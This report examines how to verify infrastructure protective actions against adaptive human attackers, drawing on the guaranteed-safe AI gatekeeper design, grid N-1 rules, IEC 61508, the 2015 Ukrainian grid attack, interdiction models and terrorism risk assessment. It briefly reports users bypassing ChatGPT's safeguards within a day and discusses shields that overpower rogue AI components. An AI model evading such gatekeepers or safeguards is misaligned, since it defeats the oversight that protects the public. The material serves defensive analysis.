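# Verifying Protective Actions Against Adaptive Human Attackers

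## What changes when the threat is a person rather than a fault?

A protective action is a step that a person or machine takes to prevent or limit harm. Infrastructure depends on thousands of them, most of them automatic. When a relay (a device that measures current and voltage) detects a short circuit inside an electrical substation, it opens the surrounding circuit breakers to isolate the station, which saves the transformers but cuts power to the customers the station serves. When a firewall detects commands from an unknown machine on their way to a water-treatment plant, it closes the connection, which may also disconnect the plant's remote operators. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a request for a sequence from a dangerous virus, but if the customer is a vaccine laboratory, the refusal delays a vaccine.

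Because every such action has a downside, its specification must cover more than the harm it prevents. For the DNA case, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires the system to reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals and to accept sequences that serve human health. An AI system would have to verify for each order that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservatively chosen bound.

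Safety engineers have long-established methods for showing that protective actions work against accidents. They collect failure rates for the parts, combine them using a diagram of the system, and present the result in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose. Unlike lightning or corrosion, a saboteur may have a copy of the safety case and use it to plan an attack.

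### From active shields to resilience

The most ambitious use of protective actions is the civilizational shield, a proposed network of defensive systems, many run by AI, that would protect a society against large-scale attack. The idea comes from the "active shields" of K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who argued for building things atom by atom in *Engines of Creation*, which Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* dates to 1986. Drexler's critics found active shields as alarming as the danger they were meant to counter. An essay in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the concept "seemingly suicidal", although its author admitted struggling to find a workable alternative.

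Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter in an online book on technology and cooperation, revisits Drexler's idea. The concern is that cheap biotechnology, robotics and nanotechnology will let ever fewer people cause ever greater destruction. The chapter proposes a network of sensors that collect encrypted data on dangerous technologies, software that analyses the data, and machines that intervene, much as white blood cells do in a body. The components would also monitor one another, so that the rest could overpower any that went rogue.

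The chapter raises two concerns about building a shield. A state that expects its rival to finish a shield first has a reason to strike before then, and the chapter offers "no simple answer" to that. The other concern is that a shield would amount to a permanent military takeover. Two of the chapter's other points matter more for verification. Enforcement machines must be verifiably limited to legitimate defence, but the chapter gives no method for verifying this. An automated defence also acts on evidence from sensors, some of which may be in hostile hands.

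A less military version of the idea has since received public funding in Britain. Nora Ammann's talk abstract, *Building Resilience for the Age of Intelligence*, describes resilience as a society's ability to prevent, mitigate, learn from and adapt to adverse events. Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The programme began in 2024 in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that allows only actions shown to meet a safety specification. By May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned to societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity.

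In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who started the programme, had already named a favourite test case, a firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness for links between two fixed points. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran such links over dedicated wires and now run them over the internet, while general-purpose AI enables more people to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. The ARIA programme funds software, hardware and control systems that should withstand attackers. This aim is smaller and much easier to check than that of Drexler's successors, who imagined machines that hunt attackers down.

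### The guaranteed-safe design

The gatekeeper idea rests on an architecture that Dalrymple and his co-authors call "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the protected system. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that a proposed action meets the specification within the world model.

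Suppose an AI controller proposes to isolate a substation. The world model computes every power flow that could follow from the grid's present state once the breakers open. The specification might require that no remaining line carries more than its rated load and that a certain hospital keeps its supply. The verifier then checks a proof that all the flows satisfy both conditions. The breakers open only if the proof holds. Otherwise, the gatekeeper blocks the action and a simpler, more trusted controller has to take over, because a grid cannot be left without control.

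This arrangement is attractive because the AI that proposes the action can remain a black box. The assurance comes from the proof, not from understanding the AI. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written code. They also accept guarantees of several strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and weaker still is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as computation grows.

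The proof establishes only that the hospital keeps its power in every future the world model contains. The designers therefore ask that the model include all relevant future effects and, where feasible, over-approximate them, which means allowing everything the real system can do and possibly more. Over-approximation will make the gatekeeper block some harmless actions, but a model that leaves out real behaviour can lead it to pass a dangerous action with a valid proof.

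Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that accounts for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an AI that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 100,000 and n at 1,000, that is about 99%. This reasoning is sensible for weather and wear, but much less so when a person is looking for the model's errors, because that person can partly control how often the system runs into them. An attacker needs to find only one error and can then return to it at every step.

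The paper gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model at all. A model can include its own uncertainty, a world in which an AI can carry out elaborate and dangerous plans must be predictable enough to model, and every safety method rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last reply seems right. The second is weaker when the planner is a human attacker, because he has to predict the outcome of only one route through the defence, while the defender's model has to be sound for all of them.

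The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that, instead of predicting what a person will do, a model can list a set of things the person might do without assigning probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for each item in the set.

### What an attacker does that a fault does not

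A transformer fails whenever its insulation gives out, but an attacker chooses the time and place. They can wait for the coldest evening of the year, when a neighbouring line is down for maintenance and the grid has the least spare capacity. Grid rules already require operators to keep the grid running after the loss of any single major component, which helps, but an attacker who knows the rule will plan to disable two.

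An attacker also observes the defence. A customer whose order is rejected learns something about what the DNA company screens for, and an intruder whose connection is closed learns which of his actions the firewall detected. Even a published test record can help an attacker, since it shows which conditions the testers covered.

When one method fails, an attacker changes to another. If a network route is blocked, he tries a stolen password or bribes a contractor. Past trials therefore lose their value as evidence about future ones, and this can happen without any malice. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene. One could infer a failure rate below one in a million miles. But if human drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, the inference no longer holds,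 even though the car has not changed.

The same paper gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated in detail for several months before making it public. Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testers find real faults that developers can repair, but a finite search by one group shows little about what a larger and more motivated group will find. The paper therefore concludes that testing alone is inadequate wherever people are actively trying to break the safety measures.

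A small calculation shows how completely a sound engineering figure can lose its meaning. Take a plant with two safety devices, either of which can prevent an accident on its own. Each fails once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the device has to act. The chance that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the chance that the second device fails given that the first has failed. If the failures are independent, the first failure makes no difference to the second, P(B | A) is still 1/1,000, and the product is one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this rule, in which two failure rates of 1/n combine to 1/n², as a standard piece of safety engineering, and for independent random failures it is correct.

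An attacker who can reach both devices, through a forged maintenance order or a shared control network, can disable the first and then the second whenever he chooses. On the day he does so, P(A) and P(B | A) are both 1. The figure of one in a million covers only wear and chance, so it doesn't measure the risk he poses.

Nor does adding devices help. Suppose that only one demand in 1,000 comes from such an attacker and that the other 999 are ordinary accidents. The chance of failure per demand is then

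(999/1,000) × (1/1,000,000) + (1/1,000) × 1,

which is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the figure in the safety case. A third device of the same kind would cut the accidental part to one in a billion and leave the total where it was, so long as the attacker could reach that device too.

In an intermediate case, the attacker can reach one device but not the other. The second device can still prevent the accident, and it fails once in 1,000 demands. That may be enough protection if demands are rare. But if the attacker can also provoke demands, for example by sending false readings, and nobody repairs the first device in the meantime, 1,000 attempts give him a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of causing the accident. With both devices intact, the chance of an accident over 1,000 random demands would be about one in 1,000. Against this attacker, separating the devices so that one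 person can't reach both matters more than the reliability of either.

### Three forms of requirement

The two devices meet one kind of safety requirement but fail others, so it matters which kind a designer intends to meet. Let d be the defence, H the harm, a an attack, and A the set of attacks that the threat model allows. The threat model sets out what an attacker is assumed to be able and unable to do.

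The familiar probabilistic form asks that harm be improbable:

P(H | d) ≤ ε, with disturbances drawn from a fixed distribution.

The pair of devices satisfies this with ε equal to one in a million. The guarantee assumes a fixed distribution, meaning that the disturbances do not depend on d. An attacker who studies the defence before choosing his method breaks that condition.

A game-theoretic specification lets him choose. Write u(d, a) for what an attack is worth to him after his costs, and L(d, a) for the defender's expected loss. The requirement is

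L(d, b(d)) ≤ c, where b(d) is the attack in A that makes u(d, a) largest.

The defender's loss must be at most c even when the attacker makes his best reply to the defence, which may be to do nothing. If sabotaging both devices would cost him £500,000 and he could extort £300,000 by threatening to do it again, his best reply is to do nothing, and the plant meets the requirement for any c that covers its ordinary accidents. If he could extort £2 million, the same plant fails. The devices are the same in both cases, so the guarantee depends on an estimate of the attacker's motives. A cautious defender can drop the estimate and assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. The requirement then becomes that the largest value of L(d, a) over all of A is at most c. This is harder to meet, but the guarantee no longer depends on knowing what the attacker wants.

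The worst-case specification goes further and asks that harm be impossible:

for every a in A, H does not occur under d.

Within the same model and the same set A, a defence that meets this also meets the other two, with zero chance of harm and zero loss from it. It is hard to define a realistic A that still allows a proof. If A lets the attacker reach both devices, the statement is false and so cannot be proved. It is also false if A limits him to one device, because the other fails by itself once in 1,000 demands.

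The usual solution is to combine the forms and require that P(H | d, a) ≤ ε for every a in A. If the attacker is confined to one device, the plant meets this requirement with ε set at one in 1,000 per demand. This combination fits the architecture of Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a world model may give each person a set of possible behaviours, some of them random, and the verifier has to check the specification against every one. A represents what the person can choose to do, while ε allows for unreliable machinery. The defender must still justify the limits on A, such as the claim that nobody can reach both devices.

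## How do infrastructure safety rules treat failures, and what do they miss?

Infrastructure safety rules limit how much a designer must assume will go wrong at once. Grid planners work from a list of failures that the grid must survive, while designers of industrial safety equipment calculate how often their devices will fail. Both methods allow for some failures that share a cause, such as a storm that brings down two lines on the same towers. Neither requires designers to do much to prepare for a coordinated attack.

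### The N-1 rule for power grids

The N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive the loss of any one of its N components. When a line drops out, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. If that overloads another line, a relay disconnects it too, and its load moves to others. Operators prevent such a cascade by keeping enough spare capacity to absorb any single loss. After a loss they re-dispatch, which means changing the output of power stations until the grid could survive another one.

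In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory planning rules. Its *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* go well beyond N-1, requiring planners to simulate a long list of events and check that the grid stays stable, that no cascade starts and that no line exceeds its rating. The rules allow customers to lose power if their only connection runs through the lost equipment. The table shows when a planner may also cut off other customers to save the rest of the grid.

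| Event | May the planner cut off other customers? | If the simulated grid fails, must the planner fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one generator, line or transformer | No, with limited exceptions | Yes |
| Loss of a generator, time to adjust, then loss of another component | No, with limited exceptions | Yes |
| Loss of a line or transformer, time to adjust, then loss of another | Yes | Yes |
| A fault plus a breaker that sticks, or a protection device with no backup that fails | Mostly not on the highest-voltage lines; yes elsewhere | Yes |
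| Loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same towers | Yes | Yes |
| Two losses with no time to adjust, loss of a whole substation, or a successful cyberattack | The standard sets no limit | No; if a cascade follows, the planner must evaluate possible remedies |

Some of these requirements also make an attacker's work harder. Planners must test selected planned outages together with the loss of one more component, which gives some protection against an attack timed for maintenance. They must also study the effects of losing a transformer that takes a year or more to replace when the owner has no spare. The current version places particular emphasis on protection devices without a backup. It took effect on 1 July 2023, and grid companies had until 1 July 2025 to draw up plans for correcting weaknesses involving such devices, according to Texas RE (2024), which enforces the standard in Texas.

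The standard assigns no probabilities to events, but its stated purpose is to cover "a wide range of probable Contingencies", and the table makes sense only if some combinations are very rare. Suppose two lines each fail once in ten years, independently of each other, and operators need half an hour to re-dispatch. The two lines will fail within half an hour of each other about once in 876,000 years, so a planner can reasonably spend little on that case. But a saboteur with two explosive charges can cause this whenever he chooses, and his attack then falls in the last row of the table, where the standard requires the least.

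Extreme weather used to receive little attention too. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (2025), by Sun Wook Kang, a planner at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes how the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered a new standard in 2023 to close a gap in the existing one on extreme heat and cold. The new standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, will require planners to assess the grid under such temperatures, identify the equipment losses to study, and define what counts as a cascade. Planners can use weather records to set a benchmark for a severe cold spell, but they have no comparable record for choosing a benchmark attack.

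### Safety Integrity Levels

Chemical plants, railways and many other industries grade their safety equipment under IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe rises too high, gets a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For equipment that works continuously or has to act more than once a year, the level depends on the average number of dangerous failures per hour. For equipment that acts less often, it depends on the chance that the equipment fails when needed.

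| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. The standard does not let a designer set a lower target for a single system, because its drafters think this is about the best that complex equipment can currently achieve.

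Nobody can test a device for 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of its parts. They normally assume that each part has a constant failure rate λ, which makes it as likely to fail in the next hour as in any other. They also need to know how far the failures of backup parts are independent. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, give the usual method. Take two parts, either of which can do the job, and suppose that engineers test both every τ hours. In its simplest form the rate of dangerous failures of the pair is

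((1 − β)λ)² τ + βλ.

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test. A fraction β of these are common-cause failures, in which both parts fail at once because of something they share, such as a bad batch of components or a flooded cabinet. The first term covers both parts failing separately between tests, and the second covers common-cause failures.

A worked example in *SIL Calculations* (2024), from the industry group The 61508 Association, shows how much β matters. It uses pressure sensors that each have a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and are tested once a year. If their failures were fully independent, a pair would have a dangerous failure rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is good enough for SIL 4. With β at 10%, the rate is 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is only good enough for SIL 3, and shared causes account for about 97% of it.

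Engineers estimate β by scoring a checklist. It has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against shared failures, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. The 61508 Association says many engineers skip the evaluation and use the most conservative value.

Raising β isn't enough to cover attackers. The Association's full example is a system with three pressure sensors, a set of controllers and two shut-off valves. It fails about once in 777 demands, or once in 295 after allowing for tests that miss some faults and for a higher β on the sensors. The pair of valves contributes most of the risk, and about nine-tenths of that contribution comes from common causes. If we raise β for the valves to 100%, so that every failure of one is also a failure of the other, the formula gives a chance of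 about one in 105 that both fail on demand. But an attacker who can disable both valves makes that chance 1, as with the plant's two devices in the previous section. The formula can't reach 1 because β only sets the share of failures that coincide, while λ still describes how often valves fail by chance.

Design errors and software bugs cause systematic failures. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of these failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a designer claim the target failure rate if the design process met all of the standard's requirements. This is defensible for bugs, since a careful process removes many of them, but an attacker will search for those that remain.

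The draft requires designers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. It also describes protective measures as essential wherever a security assessment finds a foreseeable threat, but it leaves the content of those measures to other standards, mainly the IEC 62443 series, which grades systems by the skill and resources of the attackers they should withstand. IEC's (2026) scope statement for the final text has the same limit. Voting on that text is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition still applies.

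Some specialists wanted the standard to do much more about cybersecurity. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a member of the teams that maintain the standard complained that an earlier draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. He had cut back his work on the standard because of how those teams handled the issue. His complaint is too strong for the 2025 draft, which at least makes designers consider cybersecurity, but a designer can still reach SIL 4 on paper with a calculation that leaves out attackers.

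### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the findings of an American team that visited Ukraine. The team interviewed staff at six organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

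The attackers first e-mailed employees infected Word and Excel files. They stole passwords and used them to enter the companies' control networks as if they were staff working remotely. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, concludes that weak monitoring would have let the attackers study the systems for six months or more. On the day of the attack, several people operated the circuit breakers by remote control. At one company they disconnected 30 substations, and customers were without power for about three hours.

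The breakers worked correctly when they opened on command, so even an accurate breaker failure rate would not have predicted the outage.

The assumption that failures are independent can be badly wrong. The attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes. Even if each company had an accidental outage of this size once a year, independent accidents would hit all three within the same half hour only about once in 100 million years. The companies did share some causes of failure, such as winter storms, but the attackers were a much stronger shared cause, and they adapted their methods to each company's defences.

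Reliability calculations include a repair time, which in the pressure example is eight hours for a sensor and 120 hours for a valve. The attackers in Ukraine also hindered repairs. They erased files on the companies' computers, permanently damaged the devices that carry commands to substations, and scheduled the backup power supplies of some servers to switch off. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. The companies restored supply within hours because their staff could still operate the equipment on site by hand.

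This attack does not show that N-1 failed. NERC's planning standard covers the high-voltage transmission grid, while the Ukrainian attackers struck the local networks below it, and SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low. But if attackers took out 30 transmission substations, the loss would far exceed anything the standard requires a grid to withstand. Even the loss of one whole substation belongs in the standard's last category.

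### Random failures and chosen targets

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), by the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási, compared random and deliberate damage to networks. They removed nodes from computer models and measured the average distance between the remaining nodes, counted as the number of links on the shortest path. In "scale-free" networks, most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. Removing a random 5% of the nodes from a model of such a network barely changed the average distance, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. On a map of the internet, randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had little effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the distance.

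A random failure almost always hits one of the many minor nodes, while an attacker who knows the network targets the hubs. This suggests that finding and guarding the hubs would be a cheap defence.

For power grids the advice is unreliable. Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack tested it in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test network. They used two measures of damage based only on the pattern of connections, and a third based on blackout size in a model of cascading failure. Deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures on all three measures, so the basic finding of 2000 held. But the most damaging kind of attack depended on the measure, and in individual simulations the connection measures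 correlated only mildly with blackout size.

Electricity spreads over every available route rather than following the shortest one. The electrical properties of the lines determine how it divides, and a blackout depends on how heavily loaded those lines already are. A substation with many lightly used lines may matter less than a single line that feeds a city. A defender therefore needs to model power flows, and also to allow for how operators will respond to the attack.

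### Attacker, operator and planner

Operations researchers build such models under the name of interdiction, a military term for cutting an enemy's supply routes. The simpler version has two players. An attacker chooses up to k components to destroy, and then the operator re-dispatches the surviving grid so as to cut off as little load as possible. The attacker foresees this and chooses the components for which even the operator's best response leaves the most load unserved. A fuller version adds a planner, who moves first and hardens some components so that attacks on them fail. With the planner included, the problem is

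min over d, max over a, min over y, of S(y).

Here d is the planner's choice of what to harden, a is the attacker's choice of at most k components, y is how the operator runs what is left, and S(y) is the unserved load. The L(d, a) of the previous section is the unserved load after the operator's step, and the planner seeks the d that minimizes its worst case.

A small example shows why the order of moves matters. A town uses 60 MW, supplied by one line, T. A city uses 200 MW and has two lines, C1 and C2, each able to carry the full load. The city also has a 50 MW power station that the operator can start in an emergency. The grid passes the first row of the NERC table, because losing one city line harms nobody and the rule allows an outage in the town if its only line fails.

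If the attacker can cut only one line, the worst he can do is cut T, which leaves 60 MW unserved. If he can cut two, the worst he can do is cut C1 and C2, which leaves 150 MW unserved even after the operator starts the city's power station. The worst pair does not include T, even though T is the most damaging single line to cut.

If the planner has money to harden only one line, ranking the lines by the loss each causes when cut alone would lead him to protect T. An attacker who can cut two lines could then still black out most of the city, a loss of 150 MW. If the planner protects C1 instead, the worst the attacker can do is cut T, a loss of 60 MW. No other choice of line gives a smaller loss.

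For a real grid, the operator's problem is usually simplified to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. A mathematical property called duality turns the operator's minimisation into an equivalent maximisation, which can be merged with the attacker's so that a single program searches for the worst attack. The planner's problem is harder. In one common method, the planner proposes a plan, the program finds the worst attack on it, and the planner then looks for the plan that does best against all the attacks found so far. These steps repeat until a new attack does no more damage than the planner already expected. The example takes two rounds. The attack on C1 and C2 leads the planner to harden C1. The worst attack is then on T and C2, and it does 60 MW of damage, which no other plan can reduce.

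Javier Salmerón, Kevin Wood and Ross Baldick set out the two-player version in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (2004). They tested it on standard reliability networks and found damaging attack plans with modest computing effort. The smallest network has 24 buses (the points where lines and generators meet) and a peak load of 2,850 MW. Every attack their method finds is possible within the model, so the worst-case loss of load is at least as large as the program reports. But the method is a heuristic and may miss a worse attack, so it can help a planner find weak points but can't guarantee a limit on the damage.

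*Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (2009), by the same three researchers, studied a grid of realistic size, a regional US network with about 5,000 buses, 6,000 lines and 500 generators. The model counted customers' economic losses as crews gradually repaired the damage. It solved in about an hour on an ordinary personal computer, despite the many combinations of components an attacker could choose. This time the method identifies the worst attack, given one assumption that the researchers checked by experiment but did not prove.

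Gerald Brown, Matthew Carlyle, Salmerón and Wood added the planner in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006). They applied such models to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, border patrols at Yuma, Arizona, and an electricity transmission system. They assume that the attacker sees the defences before acting, which is the right assumption when a safety case might leak. They also drew on many red-team exercises, in which people played the attacker using only public information about real infrastructure.

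The models assume that the operator responds to the attack as well as possible, so they understate what an intruder can do. In the 2015 Ukrainian attack, nobody could count on a prompt and well-chosen response while the attackers were inside the operators' control systems. If the operator in the example can't start the city's power station, the loss from cutting C1 and C2 rises from 150 MW to 200 MW.

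A cyberattack also changes the meaning of k. Someone who blows up pylons needs a team for each site, so limiting him to two or three sites may be reasonable, but an intruder needs only one set of passwords. SANS and E-ISAC list shared equipment and central control points among the possible reasons the attackers chose these three companies. If one control room operates T, C1 and C2, a single intrusion can disconnect all 260 MW, and hardening the lines against explosives won't help. For cyberattacks, the components in the model should be the systems an intruder can take over, together with everything each of them controls.

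Grid planners are beginning to work on this. RTO Insider's *TPL-001*, a page of trade-press summaries, reports that NERC has laid out a framework for including cybersecurity in planning studies. That falls well short of the binding standard on heat and cold. CISA advises companies to write emergency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation, and to isolate control networks from any network they don't trust. In the example, the planner could move C2 to a separate control room that shares no passwords or network links with the first. A single intrusion could then cut at most T and C1, so the town would lose its 60 MW but the city would stay supplied.

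## Can the danger of attack be expressed as a probability?

Planners can search for the worst attack on a grid without considering how likely it is, but a government that divides one budget among vaccines, airport guards and flood defences has to compare very different dangers. Probability is the obvious common measure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, national laboratories advising the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that grew out of studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Because attacks are deliberate decisions, risk analysts have argued about the method ever since.

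### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The best-known formula for terrorism is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability that an attack takes place, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage a successful attack would do. If a plant faces a one in 100 chance of attack each year, half of all attacks would succeed, and a success would cost £20 million, the risk is £100,000 a year, which the owner can compare with the price of a fence.

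DHS built a much larger version of this calculation for bioterrorism. It finished the first assessment in January 2006, according to an interim report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter in the full review their research council published in 2008, explains how the assessment worked.

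DHS used an event tree, a diagram that sets out what could happen, in order, with a probability on each branch. The tree started with how often terrorists would attempt an attack, went on to the type of target and to which of 28 biological agents they would use, and continued for 17 stages. Twelve stages stood for attackers' choices, and five for the authorities' chances to intercept or detect the attack. The probability of a complete path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the risk is

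R = sum over all paths s of P(s) × C(s),

where C(s) is the expected number of deaths. A typical path might have a probability of one in ten billion and lead to tens of thousands of deaths.

Experts estimated the probabilities of the attackers' choices just as they would estimate the probability of a mechanical failure. A single agent's tree could need more than 5,000 probabilities. To allow for the experts' uncertainty, the program drew 500 sets of values for each agent. DHS then ranked the agents by risk.

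### The case against the event tree

The research council's committee objected that experts had to assign probabilities to attackers' choices in advance. It thought that for decisions this complex, such probabilities "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had believed, the model's estimate of deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same.

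Another chapter of the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes a decision tree, in which the attacker takes whichever branch has the highest expected damage. Suppose experts think an attacker has a 90% chance of choosing method X, which would kill 100 people, and a 10% chance of choosing method Y, which would kill 2,000. An event tree, which weights each method's deaths by its probability, gives 290 expected deaths, while the decision tree gives 2,000. If a vaccine cuts the deaths from Y to 50, the event tree gives 95 and the decision tree gives 100, because the attacker switches to X. The two trees give similar estimates of the remaining danger, but the vaccine saves 195 lives according to the event tree and 1,900 according to the decision tree, a difference that could decide whether anyone pays for it.

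The committee also found mistakes in the mathematics. If each further attack escapes interception with probability λ, the expected number of attacks, including a successful first one, is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement from DHS's contractor gave 91. Even the correct formula assumes that λ stays constant across attacks, but the committee expected every probability in the tree to change after an attack. It advised DHS to correct the deficiencies before basing decisions on the assessment.

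*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, illustrates the problem with the 11 September attacks. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of airliners as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the others because an event tree adds up all its paths, so many small risks can make a large total, and a low probability for one particular plot need not be a mistake. The more serious fault is that the probabilities stay fixed when the defences change.

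The simple formula has a related flaw, one of several limitations Cox (2008) discusses in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. Multiplying the averages of three quantities gives the average of their product only if they vary independently, and attackers make them vary together. Suppose a plant is badly guarded one day in ten, when 90% of attacks would succeed, and well guarded on the other days, when 10% would. Its average vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, but an attacker who watches the plant and waits for a bad day succeeds 90% of the time. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox recommending models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response and then chooses a defence, as the planner does in the grid models.

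### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who obtains the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which are unlikely to work, and carries out the third. No ranking can then be right, because whichever attack the experts put first will not happen. If he instead trusts the experts and carries out the attack they think most likely to succeed, every ranking is right, even a random one.

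Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In the paper's main example, he can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without any defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one plan by spending the whole budget on defending against it, or to 200,000 for both plans by splitting the budget. An analyst who takes the odds at face value expects plan B and spends everything on defending against it. The table gives the expected deaths, which depend on what the attacker can find out before he chooses a plan.

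| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each plan would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle column, the attacker uses B if his research shows it will work, which happens 60% of the time, and otherwise uses A. In the last column, he prefers A if both would work. The defender has the same information in all three columns, so asking more experts about the two plans would not reveal which column applies.

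The attacker's research makes the defender worse off. An attacker who learns that neither plan would work stays at home, so attempts fall to 72%, but all of them succeed, whereas an attacker who has to guess succeeds only 60% of the time. Brown and Cox call the last column the safest for the defender because of the drop in attempts.

Records of past attacks can also mislead. In a hypothetical record from Brown and Cox, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, which suggests strengthening the defences against A. But the attackers know that the record mixes two groups.

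| Group | Type A: successes / attempts | Type B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attackers | 500 / 1,000 | 10 / 11 |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 / 100 | 100 / 1,000 |

For both groups, type B is about twice as likely to succeed. It looks safe only because the trained attackers rarely tried it. If a new defence made every attacker use type B and these success rates held, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The defence might still be worthwhile if type A did far more damage, which the example leaves out.

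### The case for probabilities

Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended DHS's approach. The paper's central argument is that all probabilities depend on what the person stating them knows, whether the event is a terrorist's choice or a valve failure. A chess player can think an opponent 70% likely to castle without believing that the opponent moves at random. In the same way, an analyst who gives a terrorist's choice a probability is describing his own uncertainty. Ezell and colleagues offered expected consequences only as a "useful first-order indicator" of risk.

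DHS had already made a more practical case in its response to a draft of the council's report. DHS (2008) wrote that its analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, and that they had real, if incomplete, intelligence about what terrorists do. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had said at a meeting that an analyst could reasonably sum up an intelligent adversary's decision as a probability. DHS also found that a simpler method in the same assessment confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. It acknowledged only one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results.

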